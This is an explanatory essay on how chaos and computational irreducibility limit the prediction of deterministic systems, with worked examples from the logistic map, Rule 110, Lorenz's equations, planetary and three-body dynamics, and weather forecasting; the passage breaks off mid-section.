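# Chaos and Computational Irreducibility: How Far Ahead Can Physical Systems Be Predicted?

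## In what two ways can a fully deterministic system defy prediction?

Scientists usually predict a physical system's future by applying laws of change to its present state. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead this way, but meteorologists, whose physical laws are just as firm, can forecast the weather only a couple of weeks ahead. Even when the laws leave nothing to chance, prediction can fail in two ways. The first is chaos, in which the forecaster knows the present only roughly and small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. The second is what the physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), called computational irreducibility, in which the forecaster may know both the present and the laws exactly but still has no quicker way to find the outcome than working through every stage in between.

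### States, rules and Laplace's claim

Both ideas apply to systems that consist of a state and an update rule. The state is the full description of the system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a ball in flight. The update rule turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. A forecast starts from a state called the initial condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes a checkerboard with one penny on the first square, two on the second, three on the third, and so on. Here the state is the height of the current pile and the rule is "add one". You could find the height of the last pile by building all 64, but it is much easier to notice that square n holds n pennies. This is a shortcut, a method that gives a later state with substantially less work than simulating every step.

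A system is deterministic if a given state always leads to the same later history. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace applied this idea to the whole universe in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant. To it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. His evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single object and announced its return. Alexis Clairaut had then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as the comet's, and that only human ignorance makes it look otherwise.

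Laplace's claim has two conditions. His intelligence must have complete data, and it must also be "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis", with enough capacity to work out what follows from them. Chaos makes the first condition very hard to meet, because almost complete data may be nearly useless. Irreducibility concerns the second condition.

Neither difficulty counts against determinism, because a world could have a fixed future that nobody inside it can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* criticizes Laplace's passage for confusing two separate matters, whether the present fixes the future and whether anyone could calculate it.

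In a truly random process, unlike a deterministic one, the present state does not determine the outcome. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, gives the decay of a radioactive atom as an example. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, two atoms can be in exactly the same state, yet one may decay today and the other in a century, so neither better instruments nor a faster computer would help predict when. Sornette also treats the roll of a fair die as truly random. Laplace would have objected, and he seems to have the better case, because a tumbling die obeys ordinary mechanics and the gambler only lacks exact knowledge of the throw.

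### The logistic map: a formula, but never enough digits

The logistic map is a toy model of a population that breeds once a year. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the most that the habitat can hold. Next year's population is then

x → 4x(1−x)

The factor x stands for breeding and the factor 1−x for crowding. The 4 is the highest growth rate for which x stays between 0 and 1. A population that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, then falls to 0.0225, and the sequence never settles down.

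Despite this, the map has an exact solution. Any number between 0 and 1 is the squared sine of some angle, so write x = sin²θ. Then 1−x = cos²θ, and the next value is

4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sinθ cosθ)² = sin²(2θ)

One step of the map therefore doubles the angle, and n steps double it n times:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

The formula gives the population in year 1,000 with one inverse sine, one multiplication and one sine, without calculating the 999 years before it. It is a shortcut by the definition above, so the logistic map with this growth rate is not irreducible.

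The formula is still of little use to a forecaster who has to measure the starting population. Here are two populations whose starting values differ by one part in ten thousand of the habitat's capacity:

| Year | Start at 0.3000 | Start at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

For five years the two populations are hard to tell apart. By year 14, one is close to extinction and the other has filled its habitat.

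Binary shows why. The angle can be written as θ = πu, where u is the angle measured in half-turns. Adding a half-turn to an angle leaves its squared sine unchanged, so only the digits of u after the point matter. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal, so each year one more digit of the starting value of u crosses the point and stops mattering. For the population that starts at 0.3, u begins at 0.00101111…. A year later it is 0.0101111…, then 0.101111…, and then 0.01111… once the leading 1 has crossed the point and been dropped.

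A forecaster who knows u to 50 binary digits, or about 15 decimal places, has therefore run out of information after 50 years. Improving the measurement a thousandfold adds only about ten years. A forecast for year 1,000 would need a starting value correct to some 300 decimal places, and no measurement of anything comes near that. (The average rate at which errors grow in a chaotic system is its Lyapunov exponent; in this one the error doubles, on average, at each step.)

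Wolfram discusses a close relative, the shift map, which only moves digits along in this way. He describes the resulting complicated behaviour as "a direct transcription" of the irregular digits in the starting number. On his account, the map only reveals randomness that was already in that number.

That also shows how chaos can look random. Suppose an observer tracks the population that starts at 0.3 and writes H in years when x is above one half and T in other years. The record begins T, H, H, H, T, T, T, H. For almost every starting value, such a record has all the statistical properties of fair coin tosses. Someone who had only the record could do no better than guess the next letter, even though the exact starting value determines every letter.

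### Rule 110: an exact start, but no formula

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each of which changes at every tick by a fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its neighbours. In the simplest kind each cell holds 0 or 1, and its new value depends on its own present value and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells can hold eight different patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The one that mathematicians call Rule 110 is this:

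| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The lower line, 01101110, is the number 110 in binary.)

It is easy to run by hand. Start with a single 1 in a row of 0s. The cell with the 1 has a 0 on each side, which is the pattern 010, so it stays 1. The cell to its left has the pattern 001 and becomes 1. The cell to its right has the pattern 100 and stays 0. All the other cells have the pattern 000 and stay 0. So the next row contains two 1s side by side, and the same procedure gives the row after that:

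```
row 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
row 1    0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
row 2    0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
row 3    0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
row 4    0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
row 5    0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
row 6    0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
row 7    1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

The first gap appears in row 3 because the middle of the three 1s in row 2 has the pattern 111, which gives 0.

Some facts about later rows need no simulation. The pattern 001 always gives 1, so the left edge advances one cell per tick, and row n is exactly n+1 cells wide. But nobody has a general formula that gives the interior cells of row n from the starting row. The direct method is to fill in all the rows above, which for this starting row means about n²/2 cells, or some 500 billion for row one million.

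"A single 1 and otherwise 0s" describes the initial condition exactly, so measurement error plays no part in this. The forecaster has a formula for the logistic map but lacks exact data, whereas for Rule 110 the forecaster lacks a formula despite having perfect data. Either difficulty can occur without the other, though a system could have both.

*Explaining Emergence* (2023), however, contains the objection that the word "formula" has no precise meaning until someone lists the permitted operations. The solution of the logistic map counts as a formula only because mathematicians accept the sine as a basic operation. What matters is the amount of work a prediction takes, which also needs careful definition. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Hervé Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out that it would be too strict to call an automaton irreducible only if every method must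 compute exactly the same rows. A method might compute slightly altered rows one after another and correct the last, which would save no work. Whether a shortcut for Rule 110 is impossible or only undiscovered therefore depends on a formal definition.

### Which obstacle is worse?

Wolfram considers irreducibility much more fundamental than chaos because it remains even when the forecaster has all the information there is. He is right in principle, but in practice a faster computer can overcome irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye compare numbers of steps rather than seconds because a modern machine will obviously finish a given program sooner than an old one. If a mechanical device ran Rule 110 at one tick per second, an ordinary computer could work through a month of its future within an hour, even though it would have to compute every row. Irreducibility prevents a forecast only when the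 process runs about as fast as any available simulation of it, or faster. With a chaotic system such as the logistic map, a faster computer doesn't help once the known digits have run out.

Zwirn and Delahaye also mention a third source of unpredictability, which Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s. No general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. But this undecidability concerns an unlimited future. The state of any program after a given number of steps can always be computed, if only by running it, so undecidability alone does not prevent a forecast for a particular date.

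### Asking a rougher question

Both obstacles apply to forecasts of the exact state, but people often want to know something less detailed. Nobody will ever forecast the path of Laplace's molecule of air for long, for example. A cubic centimetre of ordinary air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, each of which collides with others billions of times a second, and a small error in the position of any one of them grows with every collision.

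The pressure of the same air is easy to forecast. Pressure is the force of the molecules striking a wall, divided by the wall's area. It follows the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the quantity of gas, R a constant and T the temperature above absolute zero. Warming a sealed, rigid box from 20 °C to 30 °C raises T from 293 to 303 kelvin, so the pressure rises by 3.4 per cent, whatever the individual molecules do. The forecast is reliable because irregularities cancel out in large numbers. Among N independent molecules, the typical fluctuation is around 1/√N of the total, which is about two parts in ten billion for a cubic centimetre of air.

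Physicists call it coarse-graining when they replace a detailed description with a rougher one, such as averages over blocks of space or time. Sornette uses the air in a room to argue that irreducibility is a misleading picture of nature. He holds that behavior that looks hopeless to predict at one level of description becomes regular at another, and that irreducibility reflects a "failure to identify the relevant variables".

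The gas example shows only that one rough question has a simple answer; predicting a single molecule remains as hard as before. Not every rough description obeys a simple law, either. The record of Hs and Ts from the logistic map is also a coarse-graining, since it keeps only one fact about x each year, yet predicting it one letter at a time is as hopeless as predicting a coin toss. Coarse-graining can therefore remove regularity as well as reveal it, and researchers have to find out which it does in each case.

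### The question for a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that is far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task but still bound by physical law. It would presumably measure the world more accurately than people do, compute more, and find shortcuts and useful coarse-grainings that people have missed. But it would not become Laplace's intelligence because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism, no intelligence that is part of a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future.

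But a planner needs to predict only particular things, such as a storm, a climate or a fish stock, well enough and far enough ahead to act. How far ahead a superintelligence could predict these, and how much its long-range plans would suffer where it could not, depend first of all on how quickly small errors grow.

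## How does a small error in the starting state limit a forecast?

A forecast made with the logistic map loses one binary digit of accuracy each year. Forecasts of other chaotic systems lose accuracy faster or slower. A forecaster who knows the rate can use a short formula to calculate when the forecast will fail.

### The horizon formula

Start two copies of a system in states a small distance δ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance between them after a time t is roughly

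δ(t) ≈ δ e^(λt)

Here e is the constant 2.718… and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Strictly, a system with several variables has several exponents. The motion stretches a tiny ball of possible starting states in some directions and squeezes it in others until it is a long, thin ellipsoid, and each exponent gives the rate along one axis. Almost any error has some component along the fastest-stretching axis, and that component soon becomes much larger than the rest. The largest exponent therefore determines how fast the error grows, and λ means that exponent from here on.

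Now suppose the forecaster can put up with an error no larger than Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking the natural logarithm gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as wide as the system's full range of ordinary behaviour, T is the forecast horizon, after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

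The horizon grows only with the logarithm of Δ/δ, so large gains in precision extend it only modestly. A tenfold better measurement replaces δ by δ/10, and since ln(10Δ/δ) = ln(Δ/δ) + ln 10, the horizon lengthens by ln(10)/λ, or 2.3 Lyapunov times. Each further tenfold gain adds the same amount, however hard it is to achieve. A forecaster whose starting error is a thousandth of Δ must cut it to a millionth of Δ to double the horizon, and to a trillionth to double it again. For the logistic map λ is ln 2 per year, so a tenfold gain adds 3.3 years, which agrees with the count of binary digits.

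### Lorenz's three equations

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wanted to know whether a fluid under perfectly steady heating could flow in a way that never repeats. He simplified some equations that Barry Saltzman had derived for a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top, and kept only three changing quantities:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

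dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X measures how strongly the fluid overturns, Y is the temperature difference between its rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The constant σ relates the fluid's viscosity to its ability to conduct heat, b depends on the shape of the overturning cells, and r measures the strength of the heating. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, a little above the 24.74 at which steady overturning becomes unstable.

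These equations contain no randomness. Lorenz's computer, a Royal McBee LGP-30, took about a second to compute each step of 0.01 time units. Starting almost from rest, the simulated fluid began to overturn, oscillated with slowly growing swings, and reversed direction near step 1,650. It then kept reversing, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after several, with no evident pattern. If X, Y and Z are the coordinates of a point, the point winds around two spirals and crosses irregularly between them. Simulations from quite different starting states soon reached the same two spirals. The spirals form an attractor, a set of states that a system settles into and then moves within.

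Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost exactly determined the height of the next. He idealised the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1, in which M becomes 2M if it is below one half and 2 − 2M if it is above. Under this rule, an error of ε in the first peak grows to 2ᵏε after k peaks. Later measurements on the full equations are close to this doubling. *Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives an error growth rate of λ = 0.90 per time unit. One trip around a spiral takes about 0.7 time units, so an error grows about 1.9-fold per trip, and a tenfold better starting measurement extends the forecast by fewer than four trips.

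Lorenz concluded that for the atmosphere, which also never seems to repeat itself, predicting the sufficiently distant future is "impossible by any method" unless the forecaster knows present conditions exactly. He wrote that "sufficiently distant" could mean a few days or a few centuries.

### Pinballs, planets and black holes

Jeffrey Heninger (2023) worked out the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball table in an article for the research group AI Impacts about the limits on any intelligence. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, the ball hits a disk at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, it is off by at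 least 2L/R times d, which is 5d.

So λ is at least ln 5, or 1.61, per bounce. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or 244 million, to give 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball that should have struck the next disk in the centre may therefore miss it. A launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre would make about six bounces predictable. Making it ten thousand times more accurate, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than six more.

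Even the planets, Laplace's model of certainty, can be predicted only so far ahead. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) recounts how Laskar averaged out the planets' rapid motion around the sun and followed only the slow changes in the shapes of their orbits. His equations had 153,824 terms, but he could solve them in steps of 500 years and so cover 200 million years in a few hours of computing. The inner planets turned out to be chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years, and Sussman and Wisdom confirmed the figure in 1992 by simulating the motion directly. In Laskar's example, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the sun, after 100 million. These figures are rounded, since tenfold growth every 10 million years implies a Lyapunov time nearer 4.3 million.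 Knowing the Earth's position a billion times more precisely, to 15 nanometres, would extend the forecast by another 90 million years, a small part of the roughly 5 billion years the sun has left.

The Earth's orbit can remain stable long after the planet's position along it becomes unpredictable. Hoang, Mogavero and Laskar (2022) note in *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* that the inner planets are very unlikely to become unstable within the next 5 billion years, even though that is a thousand Lyapunov times.

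Three bodies of similar mass behave much more violently than planets around a sun. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 trios of equal masses released from rest. The three bodies move around one another until one escapes and leaves the other two as a pair. At that point the researchers reversed every velocity and ran the simulation for the same length of time. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so the simulation should return to its starting state unless numerical errors have grown too large. At the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half of the trios failed to return. The researchers then reduced the permitted error in stages to one part in 10⁷⁰, but each tenfold reduction eliminated only about 6 per cent of the remaining failures.

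They applied this to three black holes, each with the mass of a million suns, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ times the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space to break down. With an accuracy of one part in 10⁵¹, up to 5 per cent of the trios still failed, so in those cases an error of one Planck length grows to the size of the system before it breaks up. The simulations reached that accuracy, so the figure is not an extrapolation, but it assumes three isolated bodies that obey Newton's law of gravity and have no angular momentum. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, expected rotation to make trios less chaotic but found the opposite. The share that failed rose to about 30 per cent for black holes and about half for three grains of dust.

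### Which errors could better technology remove?

Better instruments reduce the error in the starting measurement, and calculating with more digits reduces rounding error. Boekholt and colleagues used about 300 decimal places, but their runs took seven hours on average, and one took a month.

Errors in the model are harder to notice than errors in the starting state. Laskar ran 1,000 simulations of the next 5 billion years with general relativity in the equations and 1,000 with Newton's gravity alone. Relativity changes the rate at which Mercury's orbit turns by only 0.43 arcseconds a year. In more than half of the Newtonian runs, Mercury's eccentricity (0 for a circle, approaching 1 for a very elongated ellipse) reached 0.9, which is high enough for a collision with Venus. With relativity, it passed 0.6 in only about 1 per cent of the runs. More accurate starting positions would not have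 made up for leaving out relativity.

Heat and quantum mechanics set a different kind of lower limit on the error in the starting state. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams. At room temperature, thermal agitation gives it a random velocity of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres a second, which moves it a tenth of an atom's width during a flight of a twentieth of a second. Heninger's figure of 12 bounces is therefore about right for a warm room. Cold and vacuum would reduce the thermal error but could not eliminate it, because no refrigerator reaches absolute zero.

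Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets the other lower limit on the starting error. A body of mass m whose position is uncertain by a has a velocity uncertain by at least ħ/(2ma), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The more precisely the position is known now, the faster its uncertainty grows, so the uncertainty after a time t is smallest when a ≈ √(ħt/2m). Heninger puts this limit for the pinball at about the width of an atom, which is far too large for so heavy an object. The formula gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, more than ten million times smaller. But the number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the starting precision, so the correction raises the maximum only from 12 to 22.

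The same formula strengthens the black-hole result. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) argues that positions are inherently uncertain below the Planck length, but this argument rests on untested theories of quantum gravity. The black-hole result does not need it. A black hole takes about 25,000 years to cross the system, and over that time Heisenberg's principle alone makes its position uncertain by about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ metres, far more than a Planck length. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart add that the pull of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs a three-body system more than either effect. A forecaster could include those bodies in the model, but would then have to know their positions too.

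### How many bits must a forecaster keep measuring?

Nothing stops a forecaster from measuring again before the horizon arrives. Boffetta and colleagues count the cost with a story about sending a chaotic system's history to a friend on Mars. The sender transmits the rule once, and the starting state to an accuracy δ. The friend computes onward until the error has grown to Δ, and then the sender transmits a correction. Each correction shrinks the error from Δ back to δ, which takes log₂(Δ/δ) bits, and the next one falls due after a time (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). Dividing the first quantity by the second, Δ and δ cancel, and what remains is

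λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time

Tracking the system takes the same amount of data in the long run whether the measurements are coarse and frequent or fine and infrequent. If errors grow in several directions at once, the sum of the exponents for those directions is usually the system's entropy rate, the number of new bits per unit of time needed to keep tracking it.

| System | λ | A tenfold better start adds | Bits to collect |
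|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map | 0.69 per year | 3.3 years | 1 per year |
| Lorenz's equations | 0.90 per time unit | 2.6 time units | 1.3 per time unit |
| Heninger's pinball | at least 1.61 per bounce | at most 1.4 bounces | at least 2.3 per bounce |
| Inner planets | about 0.2 per million years | 10 to 12 million years | at least 0.3 per million years |

The entropy rate also separates chaos from true randomness. It is finite in a chaotic system, so data arriving at a fixed rate is enough to keep a forecast accurate. In a random process whose state varies continuously, the entropy rate grows without limit as measurements become finer, because each refinement reveals unpredictable variation that coarser measurements missed.

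### Can anyone trust a computed chaotic path?

A standard computer number holds about 16 decimal digits, so a simulation of the logistic map stops following the exact path from its starting value after about fifty steps. Scientists still simulate chaotic systems for thousands of Lyapunov times and use the results. One justification is shadowing. A shadow orbit is an exact path of the system that starts from a slightly different state and stays close to the computed path for much longer than the Lyapunov time.

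Angle doubling in the logistic map shows how such an orbit can exist. Suppose that rounding adds a tiny error e₁ at the first step, e₂ at the second, and so on. Each step doubles every difference, so adding e₁/2 to the starting angle has the same effect as the first rounding error. Adding e₂/4 reproduces the second error, and adding e₃/8 reproduces the third. With all these changes made at once, the exact path from the slightly different start stays within one rounding error of the computed path at every step, for as long as the computation runs.

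That neighbour may be atypical. When a computer applies the doubling rule to a 53-digit binary fraction, each step shifts in a zero from the right, so the value reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there. This is an exact path of the rule, but almost no starting value behaves that way.

Boekholt and colleagues say that theory has not yet established when approximate simulations of gravitating bodies are reliable, and their evidence is empirical. They simulated the same trios of bodies at tolerances of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷⁰ and found that a trio could break up at very different times in the two runs. Across all the trios, however, a statistical test detected no difference between the two sets of lifetimes. The inaccurate simulations were good enough to estimate how long trios generally last, but not to predict when a particular trio would break up.

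### Where a single growth rate misleads

Boffetta and colleagues call the horizon formula "too naive to be of actual relevance" for realistic systems, partly because λ is an average over an infinitely long path, and errors may grow faster or slower over any particular stretch. They ran many forecasts of Lorenz's equations from different points on the attractor. At r = 28, the heating Lorenz used, the forecasts lasted 10.8 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. At r = 166.3 the average was 8.2 and the standard deviation 4.4, so some forecasts failed early and others lasted far beyond the mean. Systems of three gravitating bodies vary even more. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart found that errors grow fast while all three bodies interact closely and slowly while one is away on a long excursion.

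In some regions of starting states, a tiny error does not change the outcome. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports finding such regular regions at every scale in a search of starting states for three bodies, down to neighbouring states that differed by 1/320 of a Planck length. The figure of 5 or 30 per cent for unpredictable black-hole trios describes a population, so a forecaster with a particular trio would first have to find out which kind it is.

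The other reason is that the formula treats errors as very small throughout. Consider two planets and a light asteroid that moves chaotically between them. They form one system with one largest exponent, which comes from the asteroid, so the formula wrongly gives the planets the asteroid's short horizon, however light the asteroid is. Boffetta and colleagues reproduce the problem with a toy model in which a chaotic variable nudges a regular one with a strength of 10⁻⁵. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the chaotic variable grows to fill its whole range after about 33 steps, then stops growing. After that, its nudges act on the regular variable like random kicks, whose effect grows only as the square root of time, so the regular variable stays predictable for roughly ten billion steps.

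*Predictability in the large* replaces the single exponent with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. Researchers measure this rate by timing how long an error of a given size takes to grow by a fixed factor, such as two, and repeating this for larger errors. The rate equals λ for very small errors but can be far lower for large ones. For example, the atmosphere's largest exponent comes from small convective motions and is high, yet forecasters can predict large weather systems about ten days ahead, well beyond the point where the small motions become unpredictable.

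## How far ahead could weather be forecast with near-perfect data?

In Lorenz's three equations, every tenfold improvement in the starting measurement extends the forecast by the same 2.6 time units, so a precise enough measurement would allow a forecast to any date. The atmosphere, by contrast, contains swirling motions, or eddies, of every size from storm systems thousands of kilometres across to curls of air less than a millimetre wide. Small eddies change much faster than large ones, so smaller errors grow faster, and each improvement in the data adds less time than the one before.

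Lorenz worked out the consequence in 1969, in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* points out that the popular phrase "butterfly effect" fits this paper better than his paper about the three equations. The name "multi-scale butterfly effect" distinguishes the 1969 result from the one in the three-equation paper.

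### How errors climb from small eddies to large ones

Lorenz started from the energy spectrum E(k), which describes how a flow's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. The wavenumber k is inversely proportional to an eddy's size, so a large k means a small eddy. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) sets out his reasoning for a spectrum of the form

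E(k) = A k^(−n)

The eddies near wavenumber k have a typical velocity v, where v² is about kE(k). An eddy's turnover time τ is roughly its size divided by its velocity, or 1/(kv). Substituting for v gives

τ(k) = A^(−1/2) k^((n−3)/2)

Lorenz then assumed that errors in eddies of one size spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large after about one turnover time, so he could estimate the forecast limit by adding up the turnover times from the smallest eddies to the largest.

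In three-dimensional turbulence n is about 5/3, so τ is proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving an eddy's size doubles k and multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Suppose that the largest eddies turn over in a time τ₀ and that the starting data are perfect except for errors in extremely small eddies. The time those errors need to reach the largest eddies is

τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ₀

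However small the first wrong eddy is, the total never exceeds 2.7 turnover times of the largest.

With n = 3 the exponent of k is zero, and eddies of every size take the same time to turn over. The sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit. Each halving of the smallest wrong eddy then adds another τ₀, just as each extra binary digit adds a year to a forecast of the logistic map. Here are the two cases for a flow whose largest eddies are 1,000 km across:

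| Size of the eddies that are wrong at the start | Horizon if n = 5/3 | Horizon if n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 1.00 τ₀ | 1 τ₀ |
| 31 km | 2.43 τ₀ | 5 τ₀ |
| 1 km | 2.68 τ₀ | 10 τ₀ |
| 1 m | 2.70 τ₀ | 20 τ₀ |
| 1 mm | 2.70 τ₀ | 30 τ₀ |

If n is 5/3, improving the data's resolution from 31 km to 1 km lengthens the forecast by 10 per cent. Making it a million times finer still, at 1 mm, adds another 1 per cent.

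*Chaotic Hamiltonian dynamics of surface air temperature* (2018) calls predictability "smooth" if reducing the starting error can always extend the forecast horizon, and "rough" if it cannot. Most researchers have assumed that weather has rough predictability, but the paper finds signs of smooth predictability in the spectrum of surface temperature records. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from changes over days and weeks, which mostly reflect large, slow weather systems, so it provides little information about errors that start in small eddies.

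The atmosphere combines both cases. Aircraft measurements show a spectrum near k^(−3) for motions of about a thousand kilometres or more and near k^(−5/3) below a few hundred. The horizon is still finite, because the small eddies determine whether the sum converges, but it is longer than 2.7 turnover times. If the steep part covered three halvings, it would add three full turnover times and bring the total to 5.7. The argument also assumes that an error doubles its scale in one turnover time, when it might need half a turnover time or two, so it can show that a horizon exists but cannot give its length in days.

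### Scoring a forecast

To put a number of days on the limit, meteorologists need a rule for when a forecast has failed. They usually grade forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, because the ridges and troughs at that height steer the weather below. An anomaly is the difference between a value and the long-run average for that place and date. Averages are easy to forecast, so only the anomalies count. If f is the forecast anomaly at each place and o the observed one, the anomaly correlation is

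ACC = Σfo / √(Σf² × Σo²)

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast unrelated to the outcome scores about 0. Suppose the forecast for three stations was 2 degrees above average, 2 below and 1 below, and the temperatures turned out 4 above, 2 below and 2 above. The products of the forecast and observed values add up to 8 + 4 − 2 = 10. The squares of the forecast values add up to 9 and those of the observed values to 24, so the score is 10/√(9 × 24), or 0.68. The forecast got the broad pattern right despite the wrong sign at the third station.

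Vonich and Hakim (2026) note in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that the usual threshold for a useful forecast is an anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 0.6. If the forecast anomalies are as large as the real ones, with variance σ², the mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − ACC). Always forecasting the average for the date gives an error of σ². The two errors are equal at an ACC of 0.5, so a forecast that scores 0.6 is only slightly better than the average, which is why the threshold is not lower. Forecasts that score below 0.6 still contain some information, and the forecast horizon proper is reached only when the ACC has dropped to about zero.

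The scores of the best physics-based forecasts, such as those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, usually fall to 0.6 about ten days ahead in the northern mid-latitudes. These forecasts come from programs that divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture in each.

### Where the two weeks came from

Vonich and Hakim trace the idea of a two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by the American meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues, though many people credit Lorenz. In one of the first computer models of the whole atmosphere, errors had doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks.

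If forecast errors double every five days, they grow about sevenfold in two weeks. A two-week limit therefore fits starting data whose errors are about a seventh of the difference between two unrelated days' weather. If errors doubled at that rate however small they were, data ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by nearly 17 days, so the two-week figure alone does not establish a fixed limit.

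Shen and co-authors, in papers from 2022 to 2024 that Vonich and Hakim summarise, object to using Lorenz's 1969 model to support the two-week figure. They argue that the model illustrates how errors can spread but leaves out friction and baroclinic processes, through which the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles feeds storms. Lorenz himself had already accepted this criticism in 1996. The objection is a good one against the specific number of days, but it is weaker against the claim that a limit exists, which rests on the spectrum and on the assumption that errors take about one turnover time to double in scale.

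Later estimates came from much better models. Vonich and Hakim report that Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that mid-latitude forecasts would keep their skill to about day 15 if starting errors were ten times smaller than today's. That is about five days longer than present forecasts, whereas Charney's doubling time would have given a gain of 17 days. The five-day gain implies that errors of today's size double about every day and a half.

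In twin experiments from 2018 and 2020, Falko Judt ran a model twice from almost identical starting states, treated one run as the real weather and measured how fast the other diverged from it. His models had a grid fine enough to simulate the rising air of thunderstorms directly, which matters because thunderstorms amplify small errors quickly. The difference between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

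The 15-day and 17-day estimates are closer than they look, because a forecast loses its useful skill before its error stops growing. Both assume that the model is perfect, since a twin experiment measures how long one run of the model can predict another. If the model's simulated storms amplify errors too slowly or too quickly, the estimate for the real atmosphere will be correspondingly too long or too short.

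The estimates apply to a single forecast of each day's weather, but averages of many forecasts keep some skill up to about day 23. Based on experiments with a machine-learning model, Vonich and Hakim think even the estimated limit for single forecasts is too low.

### Can heat alone spoil a forecast?

In air, viscosity (internal friction) smooths out any motion below a certain size, so eddies have a minimum size and Lorenz's sum has a last term. A forecaster whose starting errors were smaller than the smallest eddy might hope to escape the limit, because air moves smoothly at that scale and errors grow at a fixed exponential rate, as in ordinary chaos.

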